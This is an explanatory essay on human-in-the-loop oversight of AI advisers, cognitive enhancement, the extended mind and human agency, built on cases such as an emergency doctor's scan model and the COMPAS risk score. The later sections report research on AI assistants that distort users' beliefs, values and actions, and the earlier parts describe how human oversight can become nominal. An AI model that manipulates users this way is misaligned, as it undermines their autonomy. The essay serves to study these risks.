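# Cognitive enhancement, AI advice and the ethics of keeping humans in the loop

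## What "human in the loop" and "cognitive enhancement" mean

Hospitals, courts, tax offices and armed forces use computer systems to help decide what happens to particular people. One system marks a possible bleed on a brain scan, another estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and another proposes military targets. In most of these settings, a doctor, judge or commander receives the output and formally makes the decision. This is usually called keeping a "human in the loop". The system acts as an AI adviser, which recommends a decision or supplies a score or an analysis for one. "Human oversight" is a wider term that covers anyone who monitors, checks, corrects or stops an AI system. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count by the researcher Ben Green of more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government decisions.

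The term "cognitive enhancement" comes from a different debate, in bioethics, about whether people should use drugs, devices or other means to make their minds work better than normal. The two debates overlap because both depend on how good a person is, or could become, at making decisions.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the vocabulary comes from arguments about armed drones. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher borrows a way of classifying robotic weapons by how much they do without a person from the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale. With a human in the loop, a weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both by itself while a person watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, nobody oversees it or can override it. Danaher argues that the same distinctions apply to any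 public decision that relies on algorithms, such as a tax authority's choice of whom to audit.

Suppose the tax authority runs a program that searches financial records for signs of underpaid tax and scores every return. With a human in the loop, an official reviews the file when a score is high, and the taxpayer faces an audit only if the official orders one. If the official is away and nobody covers for her, no new audits begin.

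With a human on the loop, the program sends an audit notice as soon as a score passes a threshold. The official watches the notices go out and can cancel one or shut the program down. If she goes on holiday, the audits continue. The quickest way to tell a human on the loop from a human in the loop is probably to check what happens when the person does nothing. With the human out of the loop, the program selects the return, notifies the taxpayer and sets the penalty, and no official can stop it.

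Danaher draws the line a little differently. In his on-the-loop version, the program automatically issues recommendations, arrest warrants or court summonses, but officials still choose whether to carry them out, which by the holiday test leaves a human in the loop at the last step. Crootof and her co-authors define a human in the loop even more broadly, as any individual involved in a single, particular decision made together with an algorithm, and they acknowledge that this includes people whom others would place on the loop. Even an official who approves everything counts for them, whereas other writers require "meaningful" influence. The narrow sense, in which no decision takes effect until a person makes or approves it, at least separates cases where the process stops if the person does nothing from cases where it continues.

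MIDAS, which Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used to find benefit fraud, is a real example of an out-of-the-loop system. It flagged people, sent them automatic questionnaires (often to mailboxes nobody checked), charged them with fraud and, if no reply came, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93 per cent of these fraud findings to be wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a human reviewer had taken part. Because this was not an experiment, the claims that reached a person may have differed from those that did not, so the gap is a poor measure of what the reviewers added. The 44 per cent error rate also suggests that human review was not a reliable safeguard. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a human in every fraud determination.

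Whether a human is in the loop also depends on how the task is defined. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift. If the task is moving the car to the requested floor, no human has been in the loop since lift operators left, but if it includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop. The same ambiguity is more troubling at the tax office. The official who must approve each audit is in the loop for every audit, but she sees only the returns that the program ranked highly, so no human is involved in the decision to leave the others alone.

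### Deciding, approving and monitoring

"Human in the loop" can refer to at least three jobs. A person can decide with advice, working through the case herself and treating the system's output as one piece of evidence. A person can review a machine's decision, receiving a finished answer and accepting or overruling it. Or a person can monitor a running system, watching many cases go by and stepping in when something looks wrong. Monitoring belongs mostly to the "on the loop" arrangement, though it is often called "in the loop" too.

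Deciding and approving are hard to tell apart from outside because both end in the same signature. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026), who directs the US government's personnel office, tells agencies when an AI output is a "principal basis" for a hiring decision, a finding that can trigger extra safeguards. He wants agencies to ask what in fact supplies the justification for the decision. Suppose an AI system summarises a job application and points to the documents behind each claim. If the official reads those documents, measures them against the requirements and would reach the same result from the documents themselves, the justification is hers. If she approves the output without checking the record, or her written reasons merely restate the system's, the output supplies the justification, even if the form records a human review.

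This is administrative guidance from one government about one kind of decision, but the distinction is useful for other decisions too. A file can show that an official wrote down reasons and cited the right pages, but it is much weaker evidence that she would have reached those reasons without seeing the machine's answer.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of monitoring, in a framework developed by a large group of computer scientists, psychologists and legal scholars. It separates the people who do a task with an AI system from the people who oversee that work. In its hospital example, a radiologist or emergency clinician reads a head scan with the help of an AI tool. Above them, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in how well the tool performs. The overseers look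 for warning signs, judge how serious they are and decide whether to intervene. They need the right information, the skill to interpret it and the authority to act on what they find. Gaube and colleagues define these as roles, so one person can do some of both, as when a radiologist corrects one faulty output and then reports a pattern of similar faults.

AI agents carry out long tasks in many steps using other software, and a single person tends to have all of these jobs at once. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a user who wants something done and has to approve the agent's actions as they come up while keeping track of the whole run. They trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the human is the operator who prevents harm, and in autonomous weapons, the person who authorises force. In machine learning, the humans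 are people whose feedback trains a model. They shape the system but don't decide individual cases.

### High stakes, and two cases

People rarely worry about who approves a low-stakes decision such as a film recommendation. *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2002) defines a high-stakes decision as one with a large possible loss, financial or emotional, and a high cost of reversing it afterwards. Its example is a homeowner on a riverbank deciding whether to buy flood insurance. A decision must have both properties to qualify, which excludes serious mistakes that are easily undone and permanent ones that are trivial.

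But the homeowner bears her own loss, while a doctor's or judge's mistake mainly harms someone else. A decision about other people is therefore high-stakes if an error would do serious harm that is hard to reverse, such as harm to life, health, liberty or livelihood. An ordinary tax audit usually isn't high-stakes, because the authority can close the file and refund the money. Taking a jobless person's income over a false fraud charge probably is, since a refund two years later does not restore a lost home. The US government's category of "high-impact" AI, which Kupor quotes, is broader. It covers significant effects on civil rights, health, housing and employment, among other things, whether or not they can be reversed.

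Two cases will help with the later questions. In the first, a hospital doctor uses a diagnostic model to assess the head scan of a patient who has come to the emergency department after a fall. The model highlights suspect regions and estimates the probability of bleeding inside the skull. The doctor looks at the same images, examines the patient and decides what to do. A missed bleed can kill, and a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary intervention. The doctor may also have information that the model doesn't use. For example, Crootof and colleagues imagine a system that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. Its estimate is sound for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusion.

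The other case is a judge with a risk score. Some American courts use COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and judges deciding on bail use comparable scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court described COMPAS as "merely one tool available to a court at the time of sentencing" and held that a judge may rely on parts of the assessment and reject others. Formally, the judge decides with advice. The ruling could not settle the empirical question of whether a judge with a full list of hearings works that way or in effect approves the score.

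The doctor often finds out whether she was right, because a later scan or operation shows whether there was a bleed, but a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have stayed out of trouble. A conscious patient can also usually refuse what the doctor proposes, while the defendant cannot refuse the judge's decision.

### Why keep a person

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers might have in mind when they put a human in the loop, including slowing a system down and protecting somebody's job. Most of the ethical argument rests on three reasons from their list and a fourth from research on automation.

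The first reason to keep a human in the loop is accuracy, since a person may catch the system's mistakes or notice facts about the case that it never received. The second is responsibility, since somebody should answer for a serious decision and software cannot bear blame or legal liability. The third is respect, since letting a machine settle something important about a person may treat them as mere data, with nobody there to hear their side. The fourth is human ability, since people who stop making a kind of decision lose the skill to make it. Mitchell and colleagues trace this danger to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", in which the operator of a highly automated system is least ready to step in when it matters most.

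One of these reasons can apply when another does not. For example, a judge who makes the combined decision slightly less accurate might still be the right person to answer for it.

### Cognitive enhancement

Cognitive enhancement means improving a person's mental capacities, such as attention, memory or reasoning, beyond their normal level. Caffeine is the everyday example. The usual pharmaceutical examples are modafinil, prescribed for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, and Ritalin, prescribed for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, because healthy students take them before exams. Brain implants and direct connections between brains and computers are more distant possibilities. Bostrom and Roache (2009), in *Smart Policy*, observe that moral concern focuses almost entirely on drugs and implants, although education also aims to improve general mental faculties.

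The definition is unclear about what counts as "normal". A doctor who takes modafinil at four in the morning may only be getting back to how she thinks at noon, which could be called repair rather than enhancement. Definitions also differ on whether outside tools count. Bostrom and Sandberg, in *Cognitive Enhancement*, include improvements to "external information processing systems", which on a natural reading would cover the doctor's diagnostic model. Narrower definitions require a change in the person.

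Arguments for enhancement can either strengthen or weaken the argument for human oversight. Suppose the doctor misses some of the model's errors because she is tired or cannot hold enough of the case in her head. If a drug, an implant or a better tool would let her catch them, then medicine or engineering might fix her weakness as a check, and the argument for keeping her in the loop becomes stronger.

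The obvious reason to enhance the doctor is that patients are better off if she misses fewer bleeds. That reason doesn't depend on the decision-maker being human. If the model alone would miss fewer bleeds than the doctor does even when she is enhanced, the same concern for patients is a reason to leave the decision to the model. How strong a reason it is depends on whether accuracy was the only reason for wanting her involved.

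## Whether an AI adviser enhances the person who uses it

Suppose the hospital's diagnostic model raises the share of brain bleeds that the emergency doctor catches. She may have become better at reading scans, or she may read them as she did before, with help from a model that reads them better. The difference matters because the hospital keeps her in the loop partly to check the model. If the whole improvement comes from the model, she is no better able than before to notice when it is wrong.

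### Definitions of enhancement

The broadest definition, from Bostrom and Sandberg, includes external systems. It requires an "amplification or extension of core capacities of the mind", wording that Bostrom and Roache also use. The core capacities are perception, attention, understanding, memory and the use of information to guide reasoning and action. The definition covers any means, so calculators and decision support software count as enhancements, as modafinil does. An enhanced person need not be unusually clever. Someone with a naturally poor memory who improves it counts as enhanced, even if it is still worse than the memory of a person with early Alzheimer's disease.

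Bostrom and Sandberg also require an enhancement to improve core capacities, not just a narrow skill or knowledge of one field. A model that only finds bleeds on head scans looks narrow. But they list decision support among the tools that amplify "specific skills and capacities", so it is unclear whether they would count such a model as an enhancement. An assistant that helped the doctor keep a complicated case in mind would fit the definition better.

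Erler and Müller, in *AI as IA*, count a technology as an enhancement if it improves some aspect of a person's functioning beyond the normal or gives her a capability that unenhanced people lack. The improvement can be narrow, such as better clinical judgment, but the person's own functioning has to change. On the usual view, which they report with some reservations, a calculator is not an enhancement because it does the arithmetic for the user without making her better at it. They suspect that most AI advisers of the near future won't be enhancements either. They therefore propose "intellectual augmentation" as a wider category for anything that improves decisions or mental performance. It includes all cognitive enhancements, but also advisers that are useful without enhancing the person who uses them.

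This wider category also includes devices regardless of how directly they work. Erler and Müller compare two brain-computer interfaces that augment attention, one by stimulating the brain to improve concentration and the other merely by alerting the wearer when her attention drifts.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, replace the yes-or-no question with a continuum. At one end, a person hands a whole task to the machine, such as translating a novel. At the other end, she has learned the machine's method and can do without the machine. Between the two is the "cognitive extender", something outside the person that improves her thinking by being closely coupled with it, and whose whole benefit disappears when it is removed. Drugs don't qualify, because they act inside the head, and neither does a newly learned rule of thumb. The definition also covers cases in which removing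 the extender leaves the person worse off than before she used it, because her own ability has declined in the meantime.

Their example of an extender is a translation program in regular, interactive use. The user knows a little of both languages, learns where the program tends to fail and corrects sentences that make no sense. Together, the user and the program translate better than either could alone. The same program can therefore be an outsourced service for one person and an extender for another.

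A person can also perform as if enhanced without any such partnership. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, with a DeepMind employee placing its stones on the board. Judged by the moves alone, the employee outplayed one of the best players in the world, but he deserved no credit for the strategy, and without the program he would have had to rely on his own skill at Go. A doctor who signs off on whatever an AI model proposes is in much the same position. Her patients may do very well, but it would still be odd to praise her for the diagnoses.

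### The extended mind

The main argument for counting a tool as part of its user comes from *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). They start with the computer game Tetris, in which a player fits falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape ninety degrees in the imagination takes about a second. Rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, and players do this partly to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a brain implant that rotates the shape as fast as the button does. Most people would call the implant's work part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers ask why the button's work should not count too, since the computation is the same and only its location differs.

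Their second case concerns beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes useful information in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook and goes too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she consulted her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto likewise believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions as Inga's memory guides hers, and that part of his mind is therefore in the notebook.

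The philosopher Brie Gertler distinguishes two claims. The first is that processing outside the brain, such as by a calculator someone always carries and uses, can be part of that person's thinking. The second, which she finds more contentious, is that a particular belief can lie outside the brain.

Not every useful object qualifies. Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, gives three rough conditions:

1. The resource is reliably available and the person typically uses it.
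2. The person more or less automatically endorses what it delivers, trusting it about as much as a clear memory and not usually subjecting it to critical scrutiny.
3. The information is easy to get at when she needs it.

Otto's notebook and the imagined implant meet the conditions, but a book in a home library does not. Mobile access to Google fails the second condition. Other people usually don't qualify either, though Clark allows rare exceptions. Since the conditions describe a relationship between a person and a resource, the same diagnostic model could be part of one doctor's mind but not her colleague's.

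Critics deny that the notebook is part of Otto's mind. On the rival view, embedded cognition, tools influence thinking, but the thinking still happens entirely inside the head. The philosophers Adams and Aizawa argue that ink on a page has meaning only by convention, while brain states have meaning without it. They also doubt that notebooks and brains have enough in common for one science to cover both. Clark replies that people can think by picturing a Venn diagram, whose meaning is also conventional, and that the processes inside a brain may be just as mixed. Clark and Chalmers accept that conscious experience may stay in the head, so their thesis does not rule out Danaher's objection that extending the mind does not bring conscious understanding.

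### Automatic endorsement and the reviewer

The second condition is a problem for human oversight because it excludes the scrutiny a reviewer is there to provide. The doctor is in the loop to weigh the model's output as she would another person's opinion, and sometimes to reject it. The model comes closer to being part of her mind only if she endorses every output automatically, and then she is no longer reviewing it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would therefore look like a sign that the model had become part of her mind.

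Erler and Müller imagine a man called Theodore who has a moral adviser on his phone and always accepts its advice without hesitation. A defender of the extended mind could argue that Theodore himself reasons whenever the device does. Erler and Müller consider this defence vulnerable because it depends on a disputed thesis. They worry that someone like Theodore could justify a serious choice only by repeating the device's rationale, and would have failed to develop an important part of himself.

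The conflict may be a matter of degree, since Clark's wording is "more-or-less" and "not usually", and people do sometimes doubt their own memories. A doctor could likewise trust the model by default and check it when something seemed off. But it is hard to know when to check, because a wrong probability on a screen can look exactly like a right one, whereas people often notice that a memory is hazy. In *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, Clowes, Smart and Heersmink observe that many apps and wearable devices are easy to use without thinking but hard to understand. Users can comfortably trust such tools by default, but get few cues about when not to.

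Otto also has an advantage over the doctor because he wrote his notebook. When he trusts an entry, he is largely trusting his own earlier judgement. The doctor did not write the model, and its estimate for this morning's patient is new to everyone, so it is more like a colleague's opinion than a memory. Perhaps a long record of results could make up for this, if someone checked them.

A more promising reply drops the requirement of automatic endorsement. In Hernández-Orallo and Vold's summary, an outside resource becomes part of someone's thinking if it is constant, highly accessible and reliable. The program their translator uses meets that standard even though she corrects it, and her corrections are part of why the pair does so well. Gertler's distinction between processing and belief also helps. The model's search for suspicious regions could be part of how the doctor reaches a diagnosis,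 even though its conclusion does not become her belief until she accepts it. The model could then extend her thinking while she still reviews it, provided she can judge its conclusion independently, perhaps by looking at the images herself or examining the patient.

Clark returned to the subject in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), arguing that it is basic human nature to build thinking systems that incorporate non-biological parts, and that recognising this should change how people see both the threats and the promises of AI. This is a good answer to the view that relying on a machine is in itself a loss of agency. It helps the reviewer less, because people can incorporate a bad tool into their thinking as naturally as a good one.

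Generative AI, which produces text or images, may also make it harder to tell what the reviewer is reviewing. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) coins the word "midtended" for hybrid processes that fall between creation directed from within a person and cognition extended into outside resources. A judge who drafts her reasons with a language model might be an example. She directs the system, it proposes wording, and she keeps some of it. When she checks the draft, she is partly checking her own work, and she may not know which of the reasons in it she held before she started.

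### Four cases, and what remains without the aid

The definitions lead to different conclusions in particular cases. In the table, a doctor uses a calculator for drug doses, copies a model's diagnosis, is prompted to look again at one region of a scan, or receives the model's diagnosis through a brain implant. The cited work discusses calculators, and the other three examples apply its definitions to new cases.

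| Case | Bostrom and Sandberg | Erler and Müller | Hernández-Orallo and Vold | Clark's three conditions | What remains on withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Enhancement | Augmentation only, on the usual view | Extender | Met if she always carries it | Her own arithmetic, perhaps rusty |
| Copied diagnosis | Doubtful, since the gain is narrow | Augmentation only | Outsourcing | Met | At most her earlier skill |
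| Prompt to look again | Plausible, if her attention improves | Augmentation, perhaps enhancement | Extender | Not met if she weighs each prompt | Her earlier skill, plus any habit she has learned |
| Implant with the same diagnosis | As for the copied diagnosis | Perhaps enhancement, for the new channel | Unclear | Met if she accepts it automatically | At most her earlier skill |

Few people worry about calculators, whether or not they count as enhancements. Hernández-Orallo and Vold note that a user only has to learn the buttons. A doctor who uses one to calculate a dose can also make a rough estimate in her head, so she will notice if the answer is ten times too large.

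The copying doctor is a difficult case for the extended mind thesis. If the model runs on every workstation and she accepts whatever it shows, she satisfies all three of Clark's conditions while contributing nothing to the diagnosis. A defender of the thesis can exclude her on the grounds that Clark and Chalmers describe a two-way interaction in which the person and the object both play an active part, whereas she only receives the model's output. Clark, quoted in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, adds that the organism remains "the core and currently the most active element" of extended cognition, but here the model is far more active than the doctor. Hernández-Orallo and Vold likewise treat a tool's lack of autonomy as crucial, because a system that completes the task by itself is a collaborator or a replacement.

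The prompt, by contrast, marks a region and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor, who looks again. Erler and Müller defend a "Socratic" moral adviser, an idea they take from Lara and Deckers, on similar grounds, because it prods the user to work out a sounder opinion herself. They add that even an adviser that recommends a definite answer can enrich a person's thinking if she considers its justification before she follows or overrides it. If the doctor learns from the prompts that she tends to skim the edges of a scan, she has internalised part of the gain and keeps it when the hospital removes the software. But if she hurries through her first look because she expects a prompt, removing the software would leave her worse at reading scans than she was at the start. Only evidence about deskilling can show which outcome is more common.

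Delivering the same diagnosis through an implant instead of a screen changes little. Erler and Müller regard a paralysed patient's control of a computer by thought as a capacity beyond the normal, so they could perhaps say the same of receiving advice without a screen. But the doctor would be no better at judging a scan. Hernández-Orallo and Vold define an extender as an external element, which fits an implant badly even though no coupling could be closer. An implant is probably worse than a screen for reviewing the advice, since advice that arrives like a memory is harder to assess with detachment. An implant that sharpened the doctor's own perception would be different, because she could use it to look for the model's mistakes.

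Withdrawing an aid measures how much a person depends on it, but it is a blunt test of whether the aid enhances them. The benefit of modafinil, like that of an AI adviser, disappears when it is withdrawn, yet a doctor taking the drug still does the thinking. Bostrom and Sandberg note that an interrupted supply can leave users impaired, and ask whether relying on outside support makes a life less worth living or less dignified. If it does, they remark, agriculture may have been a great mistake. That is a fair answer to the concern about dignity, but a hospital still needs someone who can read a scan if its model fails during a night shift.

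### If the adviser is part of the person, and if it is not

The classification can change who seems to be at fault. Clowes and colleagues describe Janet, a recruitment consultant who relies on an AI system so heavily that it meets the conditions for extension. The system turns out to discriminate between candidates by sex or ethnicity. If it is only a tool, the developer who supplied Janet with opaque software seems to be at fault. If it is part of her mind, her own thinking produced the biased decisions, and she seems responsible for them. By the same reasoning, an architect who designs a good building with drawing software gets the credit for it.

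Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that where rules forbid an autonomous system or require a human in the loop, companies will have an incentive to use extended humans instead. For example, a rule that only a doctor may diagnose would permit the copying doctor, even though the model does all the diagnosing. They call people used in this way extended "zombies" and recommend that regulators look beyond fully autonomous systems.

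Treating the adviser as part of the doctor would also make it harder to control. Clowes and colleagues quote a later paper in which Vold and Hernández-Orallo compare modifying an AI extender to modifying a brain, which would mean that manufacturers need informed consent even for an update. That protection is reasonable for Otto, but a hospital that discovers its model is missing bleeds has to be able to correct it or switch it off the same day, even if its doctors have grown used to it.

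If the adviser is not part of the doctor, it is an outside opinion, and the hospital can ask what she adds to it. Her independence doesn't guarantee that she will notice its mistakes. Hernández-Orallo and Vold propose that certification should cover what happens when an extender changes or stops working, and they ask whether candidates should sit exams and job interviews with or without their extenders. Neither result would show how well a doctor reviews the model's advice. She could score well with the model because it is usually right, and without it because she is capable, yet still accept its errors. The hospital would learn more by leaving the model on, planting wrong outputs among practice cases and counting how many she catches.

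## What human agency consists of, and how AI advice supports or weakens it

A doctor who catches every planted error is a good check on the model. People who want to keep her in the loop often also claim that her presence preserves human agency, which is roughly a person's capacity to act on her own decisions and for her own reasons. An AI adviser can strengthen one part of that capacity while weakening another, so it helps to distinguish the parts before asking how AI advice affects them.

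### Four parts of agency

The most obvious part of human agency is the power to decide against the AI's advice. A doctor has this power if she can reject the model's diagnosis and her rejection takes effect. Hospital rules may grant her this power but discourage her from using it, for instance by requiring her to justify in writing every diagnosis she rejects but none that she accepts.

She also needs to understand what in the scan and the patient's history supports the diagnosis and what would count against it. Agency also includes acting on reasons she would stand by if the patient's family asked, and being able to do the task unaided, though she may not need that ability until the model fails.

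A person can have some of these without the others. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a man who decides on an action for his own reasons, unaware that someone stands ready to force the same decision on him if he wavers. He could not have decided otherwise, yet the decision still seems to be his. A judge, by contrast, may be free to ignore a defendant's risk score but follow it because she fears the headlines if someone she releases commits a crime, a reason she would be embarrassed to give in court.

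In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) use a related notion that can be looked for in records of real conversations. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into ranking economic needs above wildlife when she doesn't really hold that view. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates her position, which she sends because she is short of time. She is disempowered in that last case even though she could have written the comment herself, because the definition concerns what happens to a person rather than what she is able to do. Losing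 a skill therefore counts as disempowerment only if she needed the skill to see the facts, judge them or act on her values.

### Two doctors, one diagnosis

Suppose two emergency doctors, Ruth and Helen, each see a patient who has fallen. In both cases the AI model gives a high probability of a bleed and highlights a thin strip along the inside of the skull. Both doctors correctly diagnose a bleed, and their files look the same.

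Ruth had read the scan before she looked at the model's output. She had noticed the strip but thought it might be a blur caused by the patient moving. The highlight made her check the neighbouring images, where the strip continued, and she then found that the patient was taking blood thinners. Helen looked at the probability, glanced at the highlighted region and signed.

Ruth could have rejected the diagnosis, she understands what supports it, and she acted on reasons that she can give. Helen has the same authority, but she has so little information of her own that she would hardly ever have a reason to use it. She also knows very little about what supports the diagnosis. It is less clear whether she acted on reasons she endorses. If she has studied the model's record and concluded that it reads such scans better than she does, "the model is usually right" is a reason she could defend to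 the family. But she would have the same reason for every patient, including those the model gets wrong.

Neither diagnosis shows whether the doctor could have made it alone. Helen may have thirty years of experience and be saving time for a sicker patient, while Ruth may be a trainee who would have dismissed the strip as a blur if the model had not highlighted it.

We can tell the two apart by asking what each would have done if the model had given a low probability for the same scan. Ruth might still have worried about the strip, but Helen would probably have sent the patient home.

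Measuring how closely a person's decisions match the machine's would not show whether the person depends on it. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should be modelled as part of the self, and they suggest using the mutual information between a person's decisions and an AI system's to measure how tightly the two are coupled. Mutual information is zero when one party's decisions don't help predict the other's, and it rises as the prediction gets better. Suppose half the scans in a set show a bleed, and the model reads all of them correctly. If Ruth reads them independently and also gets them all right, while Helen copies the model, both doctors' decisions match the model's every time. Both score one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no decision, although only Helen depends on the model. Gutoreva and her co-authors also propose measuring how far people diverge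 from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions, which would distinguish the two doctors if the conditions included scans that the model gets wrong.

Helen's deference is not a fault in itself. Sharma and colleagues point out that adults sometimes hand over authority voluntarily, and that treating medical professionals as authorities is common and appropriate. Helen's patients defer to her in the same way. Her deference was a problem here because the hospital counts her as a check on the model, and this time she did not act as one.

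### What good advice adds

A person cannot choose an option that never occurs to her. If an AI adviser lists a rare cause of the patient's symptoms that Ruth had not thought of, she has more options to choose from and understands the case better when she decides. AI advice can also help people who are subject to expert decisions. Sharma and colleagues observe that a doctor controls both a patient's treatment options and much of the patient's understanding of his own health. A patient who has already asked a good AI system about the alternatives may be better able to question what the doctor proposes.

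Advice can also help people do what they already mean to do. Ruth thinks a doctor should check every part of a scan, but at four in the morning she sometimes skims. A prompt that sends her back to a region she skipped helps her act on her own standard. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, measured a benefit of this sort in Norway. They followed thirteen endoscopists (doctors who examine the bowel with a camera) as they started and stopped using software that marks possible polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. The seven less experienced doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more in 31.9 per cent of examinations before they had the software and 39.5 per cent while using it. The six experienced doctors did not improve.

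The remaining argument is that AI advice can save effort. Attention is limited, and a doctor who spends less of it searching images can spend more on the patient's history or on explaining the choices to the patient's family. Gutoreva and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour, in which people set goals, interpret context and make the judgements that depend on values, while AI recognises patterns and integrates information quickly. We would need evidence that doctors use the time this way, since a hospital may give them more patients instead.

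### System 0

Some arguments that AI advice erodes agency concern what happens before people deliberate. Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Mitchell and colleagues argue that people approve an AI agent's routine requests without much thought because routine decisions favour System 1 and people do not easily switch to System 2 mid-task. Massimo Chiriatti and his co-authors have proposed adding a "System 0", consisting of AI systems that process information before either kind of human thinking begins. Gutoreva and colleagues draw on this theory to argue that AI shapes what people attend to before they consciously deliberate, and that conventional oversight cannot reach this influence.

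In the emergency department, software could start to influence which evidence Ruth weighs before she opens a scan. It may determine which patient's images appear at the top of her list. It then highlights one region, so she looks there first, and it may offer a draft report that mentions a bleed but not a fracture. She might reason carefully from that evidence and sincerely endorse every step, yet never think about the fracture.

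Some evidence suggests that software changes where people look. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and co-workers in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when detection software was on. This is consistent with the System 0 claim, but looking around less could also be efficient if the software points to the right places.

Something always shapes what people consider, even without AI. A referral letter, a textbook or a triage nurse can direct a doctor towards one diagnosis and away from another, and few people think this destroys her agency. AI differs mainly in scale and uniformity. The same model can direct thousands of doctors away from the same region of a scan, while two nurses will probably overlook different things.

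The claim that oversight cannot reach this level also seems too strong. A hospital can have Ruth record her own reading before she sees the highlight, one of several measures that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. That would not help a patient whom the model had placed so far down the list that Ruth did not see him in time. Examining how the software orders the list is a job for the people who design and audit the system more than for the doctor on duty.

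### Moral advisers

Deferring to AI advice is harder to justify on moral questions than on scans, because no later operation reveals whether a moral judgement was right, so an adviser cannot build up a record of confirmed answers. Two designs in the philosophical literature make the choice unusually clear.

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), Giubilini and Savulescu propose an adviser that gathers the relevant facts and recommends what the user should do, given those facts and her own principles and values. They base it on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who is dispassionate, disinterested and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, which would give everyone the same verdict, the adviser would give verdicts that depend on the user's values. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that it would respect and even increase her moral autonomy by helping her live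 up to her own principles, which people often fail to do because they lack information or are biased.

Lara and Deckers think an adviser of this kind leaves its user too passive. Their Socratic assistant asks questions, supplies facts, and points out vague concepts and gaps in the user's argument, but she has to reach the conclusion herself.

Suppose a patient's son asks Ruth not to tell his father how serious the bleed is. She has told her adviser that she values honesty and respects families' wishes, and that honesty usually comes first. The recommending adviser tells her to inform the father. The Socratic assistant asks whether the father has ever said how much he wants to know, and whether she would accept not being told if she were the patient.

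Ruth can ignore either adviser, so she is equally free to decide otherwise. The two differ in where her reasons come from. The recommending adviser has to treat her values as settled, but people often discover how much they care about honesty only when it conflicts with something else they care about. Sharma and colleagues similarly hold that each person must discover her values for herself. On their severity scale, an assistant that offers several perspectives and helps a user clarify her own values scores "none" for distortion of value judgements. By that standard the Socratic assistant does better, and it also gives Ruth practice in moral reasoning.

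But questions can steer a person too. Whoever chose to ask about the father's wishes has already made them more central than the son's distress, which is a gentler form of System 0. The Socratic assistant also depends on Ruth to answer its questions well. A prejudiced doctor might only learn to argue better for her prejudice, whereas an adviser that said "you are treating this patient differently from the last one" might have stopped her. With six patients waiting, Ruth may not have time for the questions. The Socratic design seems better for someone who is developing her judgement, but its advantage is less clear for someone who has thought about the issue for years and wants to check her consistency.

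### Disempowerment in real conversations

People may not want a Socratic assistant. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They used a smaller Claude model to discard irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one to rate the rest for disempowerment, from "none" to "severe". They mainly rated the potential for disempowerment rather than whether it had happened, because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values.

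Severe potential for distortion was rare. In its summary of the research, Anthropic puts the rate at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions, where a user hands value-laden decisions to the AI. Mild potential was far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 daily with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

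About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm of some kind, compared with roughly 5 per cent of those about healthcare and wellness and under 1 per cent of those about software development. In the conversations flagged for value judgements, users almost always asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and seldom pushed back on the answer. Users flagged for distorted actions often had the AI write complete messages to partners or relatives. Signs of actual harm were rarer still. The researchers found signs of distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted action in 0.018 per cent, including users who sent an AI-drafted message and later wrote "it wasn't me". They found none for value judgements, but someone whose values have shifted may not notice, and someone who regrets taking advice may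 never go back to tell the chatbot.

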